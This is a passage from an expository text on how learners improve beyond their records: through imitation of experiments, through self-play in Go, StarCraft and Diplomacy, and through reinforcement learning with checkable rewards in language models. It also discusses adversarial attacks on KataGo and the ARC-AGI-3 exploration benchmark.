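The network learned by behaviour cloning and took no actions during training. In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D. When the network could act there, it ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given E its highest value so far or setting the variable most strongly correlated with E.

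In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked which ones. The network learned to test exactly those five, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the records contain the results of deliberate experiments. They are therefore evidence about the effects of actions, even though the network learned from them passively. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper don't become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

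Ortega's problem doesn't arise either, because the expert's experiments didn't depend on anything hidden from the network. The expert started with a randomly chosen variable and went through the rest in order, and the network was given every result that the final choice relied on. The problem also wouldn't arise with the two boxes if the recorded expert hadn't known where the prize was. It would have opened one box and, in the half of cases where it found a frog, opened the other. An imitator could learn that search from the records.

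The network still has to act in a new system, because its training data contain no evidence about which arrows are in that system's graph. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by removing the experiments from both training and testing. Some networks started pursuing the goal immediately, and others first observed the variables without intervening. The networks that observed first did better than those that didn't, but both did much worse than the network that could experiment.

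The training records also had to be varied. The network handled new graph structures well after training on 1,277 different ones, less well after 428, and poorly after 195.

Explanations in words can supply what the recorded actions leave out. In another task, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so nobody could tell from the records which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three, and explanations about colour or texture worked the same way. Scientific writing contains many such explanations. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models pick up causal knowledge from it because the writers understood the causes they were describing.

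Lampinen and colleagues expect learners that also train on their own actions to be more robust in general, and they don't claim that learning from records is as good as learning by acting. Their graphs were small and had no loops, the supply of expert records was effectively unlimited, and few different experiments were possible. Programmers also gave the expert its way of experimenting, so the network never had to discover a good strategy that was missing from its records.

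## Self-play as a source of new opponents and new moves

Through *self-play*, a learner generates its own data by playing a game against current or earlier copies of itself, and it can find strategies that appear in no record. If one copy tries an unusual move, another has to answer it, and the result is evidence about both the move and the reply. Self-play can therefore produce the one-sided deviations that Cui and Du proved a log of games may lack. Losing a practice game also has no consequence beyond the computing time used.

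The best-known examples are two programs that DeepMind built about ten years ago for Go, a board game where players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. The two programs allow an unusually direct comparison because only one of them started from human games.

### AlphaGo, which began from human games

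*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. Its training started with behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games played on an online server. The network predicted 57.0% of held-out moves correctly, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

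A copy of this network then improved through self-play. In each game it faced a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, and every move it made received the final result $z$, which was $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. Training changed the network's weights $\rho$ in the direction

$$\Delta\rho\ \propto\ z\,\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a\mid s)}{\partial\rho},$$

which makes the moves of a won game more likely and those of a lost game less likely. A bad move in a won game also becomes more likely, but over many games bad moves turn up more often in losses. The self-play network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead at all, it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best previous network trained only on human games had won 11%.

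Human data remained useful for suggesting moves. AlphaGo picks its moves by *tree search*, which explores possible continuations from the current position. One network suggests moves to examine, and a second, the *value network*, estimates who will win from the positions the search reaches. The imitation network was better at suggesting moves than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people choose from a wide range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

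Self-play was more useful for the value network. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a value network trained on human games memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the two errors became 0.226 and 0.234.

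### AlphaGo Zero, which began from random play

A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of Go. A single network gives both a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result, and it improves by repeating four steps:

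1. The best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations in a tree search and favours the moves that the search examined most.
2. For every position, the program records $\pi_a$, the share of the search that went to each move, and $z$, the eventual result.
3. The network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games to predict both. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it minimises
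$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a.$$
4. The new version plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself. The network learns to predict what the search will choose, which gives the next search a better starting point. Even at the end of training, the program played much better with search, with a rating of 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

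The search also does the exploring. In each simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_bN(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, like the one in UCB1, except that it also depends on the network's opinion of the move.

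This dependence could keep a good move out of the search. Suppose $c=1$ and the search has run 100 simulations, 80 of them through move A, which has an average result of 0.40 and a probability of 60%. A's score is about 0.47. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% starts with an average of 0 and scores 0.01, so the search does not choose it. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities for the current position, with a weight of one quarter. If the noise is 20% for the untried move and 0% for A, the untried move's score rises to about 0.51 and A's falls to 0.46. The search then tries the move, and stops choosing it if the results are bad.

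After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This margin is little evidence about the effect of human data, because the new program also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. The human games may not account for that whole gap, since Master also used hand-designed inputs.

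### Moves that people had not played

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human games, and tested all the networks on games between professionals:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

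The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours, even though the self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves. This does not prove that the self-play player's moves were new, because the human-trained network also failed to predict 45.7% of the professionals' moves, and professionals often disagree with one another.

AlphaGo Zero's corner play is better evidence. Go players have developed many *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner, and the program rediscovered several of them during training. After ten hours it preferred a weak corner move, and after 47 hours it most often played a sequence that professionals also use. Later it preferred a previously unknown variation. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", a type of capture that can run across the whole board, but the program learned them only late in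 training.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the method is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. That is fair with respect to human games, but people still had to supply the exact rules, which the program used to simulate moves and score finished games. Unlike a learner with a fixed log, the program could correct its estimate of an overrated move by playing it. The comparison with the human-trained network doesn't show how much a learner could get from the same human games by offline reinforcement learning, because that network chose its moves by imitation.

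### Why beating the latest copy is not enough

A learner that trains only against its latest copy may cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first copy always plays rock. The second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new copy beats the one before it in every game, so it would pass a test like AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule, yet the fourth copy is no better than the first. Silver and colleagues saw no such cycling in Go, where a player who beats a strong opponent usually also beats weaker ones.

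*Fictitious self-play* avoids the cycle by training each new copy against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. After rock and paper, the best reply to the mixture is paper again, and scissors becomes the best reply only once paper is common enough. If a copy changes its move only when another is strictly better, 28 of the first 109 copies play rock, 36 play paper and 45 play scissors. An opponent who knows these proportions can win only about 0.08 a round on average, by playing rock. After about 10,000 copies, each share is within one percentage point of a third. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee applies only to the mixture, because each copy still plays a single move and loses to anyone who predicts it.

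### AlphaStar's league

Cycles matter more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. Many of its strategies beat one another in circles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, which trained in a *league* of opponents. All the players began as imitators of recorded human games and then improved by reinforcement learning in three roles:

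- *Main agents* play against themselves and against all past players in the league. They meet past players more often the more they lose to them. If three past players beat a main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, it faces them in the ratio 6:3:1.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* play against all past players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

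The program regularly adds frozen copies of each player to the league, so a main agent has to keep beating old strategies as well as new ones. It sometimes resets the exploiters to the human imitator so that they search for weaknesses afresh. An exploiter can play poorly in general, as long as it has found something the main agent handles badly. The league had 12 learners and produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

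On the game's public online server, the imitator ranked above 84% of human players and the final main agents above 99.8%. Smaller experiments on one map separated the effects of the different opponents. A learner trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of one that also played against past players. But the plain self-play learner forgot more of how to beat its earlier versions. Its lowest win rate against any of them averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other learner. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

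Human games were much more important here than in Go:

| Training, on one map | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, also guided by strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

The learner without human data did worse than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which had a rating of 418. To explain this, Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a learner that has become good at fighting with ground troops. If it builds aircraft, it loses more games at first because it doesn't yet know how to use them. To discover that aircraft can be better, it has to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce. Human games include such strategies,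 and the penalty stops the learner from abandoning them before it has learned to use them. The experiments were short, so they don't prove that a learner could never learn the game through self-play alone.

The online matches were also an easy test in one respect, because AlphaStar played anonymously and opponents could not study it over many games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) continues this work with exploiters that pursue specific goals and agents that model what their opponent is doing. The paper reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses.

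### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a public Go program that learns through self-play, in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested it against opponents trained specifically to beat it. They expected KataGo to be hard to exploit, since self-play should already have found the easy exploits.

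Wang and colleagues trained an *adversary* by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary found a trick that got KataGo to end the game too early, but the trick worked only when KataGo searched very little. They blocked it with a fixed rule and trained again.

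The second adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. More search helps only partly. The number of *visits* measures how much a program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

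The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats people, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. The results form a circle here too, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's method from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

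The adversary served the same purpose as a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, but it began after KataGo's training had ended. KataGo could not change its policy in response, so the obvious next step was to add such attacks to its training.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program and trained new adversaries against each one.

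The first defence was already part of KataGo's public training. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The trained program defended well against the original adversary. But one new adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't legally recapture. Another used the ring attack again, with a larger, longer ring.

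The second defence was a repeated contest between attacker and defender:

1. Train the defender with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, until its win rate stops rising.
2. Train the adversary against the improved defender until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary it met, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the computation spent on the final defender, and beat that defender in 81% of games at 512 visits with another version of the ring attack.

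For the third defence, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo's network processes the board mainly through small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers used self-play to train a new program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional level when it searched a lot, but a retrained version of the original adversary beat it too.

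| Defence | Later attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

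The defences did stop nearly all the attacks that the defender had trained against. Defending against a known attack also took much less computation than finding a new one, and over the nine rounds the adversaries used 18 times as much as the defender. More search weakened some of the new attacks. The fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, although the last of the nine adversaries still won 42% of games at a much higher search level.

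The defenders failed to learn the general idea of the ring attack. A person who understands it can easily defend against every version, but the programs seemed to learn particular shapes of ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself may be the cause, because playing only one opponent, which is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way, may discourage exploration. Neither copy builds large rings to attack, so neither has to learn how to defend against them.

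This is still a hypothesis. The vision transformer result counts against one rival explanation, but the programs that lost to the attack have much more in common than self-play, and Tseng and colleagues accept that the cause could be deep learning more generally. Testing their suggestion would require training an equally strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attacking it in the same way. They recommend trying this kind of training, finding ways to generate many different attacks with less computation, and letting the defender keep learning while opponents look for its weaknesses.

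### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play has a different limit in games where players benefit from cooperating. Suppose two people meet on a narrow path, and each steps to the left or to the right. If both step to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they bump into each other and score 0. Two copies of a learner may settle on the left and score 1 every time, but each will score 0 if it later meets people who keep to the right. The copies can't learn from self-play which side other people use, because both conventions score equally well between copies. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy scores at least as well on average against any opponent as it does against a copy of itself.

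Players of the board game Diplomacy have both shared and conflicting interests. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, but they usually need one another's support to gain any, and they all reveal their moves at the same time. In the *no-press* version they cannot talk, so they have to signal and recognise cooperation through their moves alone. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent by self-play without human data. It reached superhuman strength in a purely competitive two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, its play was incompatible with that of agents first trained on human games. The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in it.

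A follow-up from 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. Each player maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $u$ is the expected score, $\tau$ is a policy that imitates people, and the second term is a penalty that grows as $\pi$ departs from $\tau$. On the narrow path, suppose 90% of people keep to the right and $\lambda=0.1$. Two copies that always keep left get $1-0.1\ln(1/0.1)\approx0.77$ each, and two that always keep right get $1-0.1\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.99$. The penalty makes the human convention the better one, while a large enough gain in score can still justify a departure from it. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two agents trained this way each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

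## What trial and error adds to language models trained on text

The Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play learned first by imitation and then by practice. Developers train many large language models in the same order, first on human text and then on problems where a program can check the answers. Researchers disagree about how much the second stage adds.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict each token of a human-written text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ from the tokens before it, by minimising

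$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining is behaviour cloning with the log loss. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the people who wrote the text are the demonstrators. Researchers call the result a *base model*. Like the chess imitator described earlier, it may do better than any one of its demonstrators, and like the network trained on an expert's experiments, it can learn ways of finding things out. But the model never tests its own answers during pretraining.

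### Practice on problems with checkable answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* does test such answers. The checker may compare the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, or run a program against a set of tests. A widely used algorithm called GRPO works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, for example 8 or 16.
2. Give each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.
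3. Score each answer against its group:
$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$
where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Adjust the model's weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score, just as all of AlphaGo's moves in a self-play game shared the final result. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, and the model gets evidence about its own mistakes.

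### Problems the model never solves

GRPO explores only through the randomness in the model's sampling, with no bonus for novelty, so it depends on the model sometimes finding a right answer by chance. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, $k$ independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.001$, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% in 16 samples and 63% in 1,000.

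If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the problem has no effect on the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these *zero-advantage groups*. They point out that such groups are most likely on exactly those problems where the model most needs a new approach. (A group in which every answer is right also has zero scores, but there the model has less to learn.)

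Pretraining makes the search much easier than it was for the random player in the 20-step lock. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the solution in 12% of attempts. Practice can improve such a model quickly because it has these successes to learn from, which a random player almost never gets.

Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems that it never solves at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied a family of problems for which no sampled answer from the base model passed every test. Training first rewarded the model for the share of tests each answer passed, then only for passing all of them. For about 450 training steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of answers passed every test. Then the model found the key strategy, and by the end of training it solved nearly all the problems in that family. Most problems don't come with a way to give partial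 credit, so someone has to design one.

### Does practice add abilities or make them more reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this kind of training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers passes the check. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all.

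Training can raise one and lower the other. In this made-up example with two problems, practice makes the model much better at A and costs it a rare solution to B:

| | Solves A per attempt | Solves B per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After practice | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

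With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck even if its reasoning was wrong, so the researchers read each model's answers to the hardest problems it could solve. On one benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because passing a whole set of tests by luck is very hard.

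They also found that the trained model's answers were probable under the base model, so the base model could easily have written them. This evidence is thinner, as it comes from two problems with 16 answers each. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers varied again did not close the gap either.

Imitation did better in one of their comparisons. In *distillation*, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every $k$. It had learned solutions that it would hardly ever have found by itself. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so the small model was partly copying the results of another model's trial and error.

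Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about practice in *ProRL* (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. If they are right, Yue's trained models may not have practised for long enough.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be "in" the base model. A model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any solution, but so will a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and base their argument on base models succeeding within realistic numbers of samples, such as 128 or 1,024. But someone who asks a question once and can't check the reply gets little from a model that is right once in 500 attempts. For that person,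 a model whose success rate rises from 0.2% to 80% has in practice gained a new ability.

### How the base model limits the search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical account of how much the base model matters. They treat a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. The learner seeks the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the best policy under this penalty, the base model's coverage is

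$$C=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the coverage ratio from the first section, with the base model as the logging policy. A high $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if the best policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.0005, the ratio is 1,000.

The learner has to generate answers and check them. A method that explores only by sampling from its current policy may need around $C$ checks before it sees a good answer. Algorithms that deliberately seek out informative answers can avoid this, because the number of checks they need doesn't depend on $C$. That helps when each check requires paying an expert or running a slow proof checker.

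The number of answers the learner has to *generate* is another matter. For any algorithm in their framework, it is at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The second term is there because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is about 22,000. So clever exploration can save a great deal of checking, but a good answer that the base model almost never writes is still expensive to find. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few checks and keeps the amount of generation polynomial in $C$, by spending extra computation on choosing which answers to check.

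One result suggests that, under further assumptions, a learner can weaken this limit by exploring token by token. The base model then has to give a reasonable chance to each good token, rather than to the whole answer. If it has a 50% chance of getting each step of a 20-step solution right, its chance of getting the whole solution right is only about one in a million. The learner has to be able to return to a partial answer and try other continuations, as Go-Explore did with saved games. This is easy with text because the computer can store any unfinished answer.

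The proofs apply to a simplified family of models, including networks where training adjusts only the last layer. They show that coverage can be a hard limit, but they don't establish how good any real base model's coverage is.

### Experiments that narrow the dispute

Nobody knows exactly what is in the pretraining data of most large models, so it is hard to say what trial and error added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted only if every reasoning step was right. The base model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20.

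On problems with up to 10 operations, practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42%. Practice on problems that were much too hard brought no such gains, as expected from the zero-advantage groups. On this account, the two sides had been testing different things, since pretraining already covers standard maths and programming problems well.

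A second experiment put the same arithmetic into an unfamiliar kind of story. When simple examples of that story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, practice failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When they made up 1%, practice worked even on problems with 20 operations. So the model needed to see enough simple examples in pretraining, but not the hard problems. These models had only 100 million parameters, and they were trained on generated arithmetic, which is far less messy than real text.

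Combining known skills can look like a new ability. If practice raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 95%, the success rate of a 20-step solution rises from about 1% to 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks builds solutions the base model didn't have. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when it had practiced on single problems. For the largest model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that practice on a number puzzle called Countdown carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with an unfamiliar structure.

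The results are less encouraging when a problem needs a different strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate maths skills, but no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that needed a qualitatively new approach, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Cai and colleagues gave the model a small amount of help where its own search failed. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the edge of what the model could do, trained it on worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then let it practise. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary practice lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this is evidence for combining practice with instruction, even very brief instruction, but it doesn't settle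 what practice can do by itself.

#### A few tokens, and recovery from mistakes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a base model and its trained counterpart on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Trial-and-error training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. To see what training changed within an answer, the researchers let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

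Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, typically before checking something. But when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The word helps only in the right places, so the base model lacked more than a habit that a rule could add.

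With 256 attempts (pass@256), the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead was statistically clear over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that none of this proves that practice creates solutions the base model could not have written. It does show that the trained model's pass@256 can understate the value of its choices, because its answers are less varied than the base model's.

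The results differ when the model acts over many turns and sees the outcome of each action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as writing code with feedback from tests, querying a database and crossing a frozen lake in a grid game. The base models did not catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning as the number of attempts grew.

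The trained model's individual actions were no better on average than the base model's. When both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in 46.8% of cases in the coding task and 42.8% in the lake game. The researchers also inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn. After such an error, the trained model chose the better action in about two thirds of cases in both tasks. It went on to succeed in 51% of lake games, compared with 39% for the base model, and in 38.5% of coding tasks, compared with 23%.

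The kart driver got this same benefit from DAgger. But when the researchers allowed only a few turns, the benefit shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better.

These experiments also suggest how a trained model can exceed its base model's pass@k. Most of the trained model's individual actions were plausible under the base model, but the trained model was far more likely to combine them into successful sequences. When a task has many steps, a small change in the odds at each step is enough to produce this large difference.

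### Exploring without changing the weights

A language model can also explore after training. Its weights stay fixed, but each action and its result become part of the text it reads before the next action. Researchers call this *in-context* exploration. A model that explores this way resembles the policy with memory that took the back lane a few times and then settled on the better road.

The early tests used bandit problems. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) described the options and the results so far in the prompt and asked the model to choose again. Other researchers had already shown that networks can explore in context if they train on the records of reinforcement learning agents or experts. The 2024 study tested whether ordinary language models would do so without such training. According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions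 between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), work of this kind shows that prompting is enough in some cases, while others need an explicit bandit algorithm.

In a bandit problem, the player at least knows the options and what counts as a reward. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test without this information, made up of new turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo action, and can click on a cell, but gets no instructions. It has to find out what the actions do, work out what winning means, and plan how to win. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge is of little help. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished the first time they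 saw them.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person with a good result took $h$ actions on a level and the program took $a$, the level's score is

$$S=\min\Big(1.15,\ \frac ha\Big)^2.$$

Suppose $h$ is 10. A program that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The test cuts a program off after 50 actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a program that matches the human on the first three and fails the fourth gets $(1+2+3)/15=40\%$. Reasoning and other internal work do not count as actions.

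*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) objects that the squared ratio penalises exploration and favours working things out in advance. It does, but the human figure also includes the moves people used to learn the rules. The test therefore measures how efficiently a player explores, as regret does. A program that tries every action in every position may finish a level and still score almost nothing.

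When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50% (as revised by the foundation in April). For these official scores, the foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no *harness*, which is extra software that supplies tools or strategies for the task.

A harness can greatly change a model's score. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another public game, it scored 0.0% with or without one. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough to play them if people supplied the right strategy, but that such strategies do not carry over to unseen games.

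The foundation also argues that models reason well only in domains that their base model already covers and where training has offered exact feedback. The release scores fit this view, but they cover only the models of March 2026. A later model that solved most of a set of unfamiliar games would count against the strict version of the claim, although its score could partly reflect practice on similar games. The foundation believes that developers' training data included many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, because a Google model used the benchmarks' colour code when it was not in the prompt. Even after such practice, a model can learn the rules of a new game only by playing it.

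### The case for experience and the case for pretraining

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect agents to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can't take agents far beyond what people already know. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi see a similar opportunity in mathematics and programming, where a model that keeps proposing answers and gets reliable feedback on them could eventually find things that no person has found. AlphaGo Zero's previously unknown corner variation is a small example, and better imitation of the old games would not obviously have produced it.

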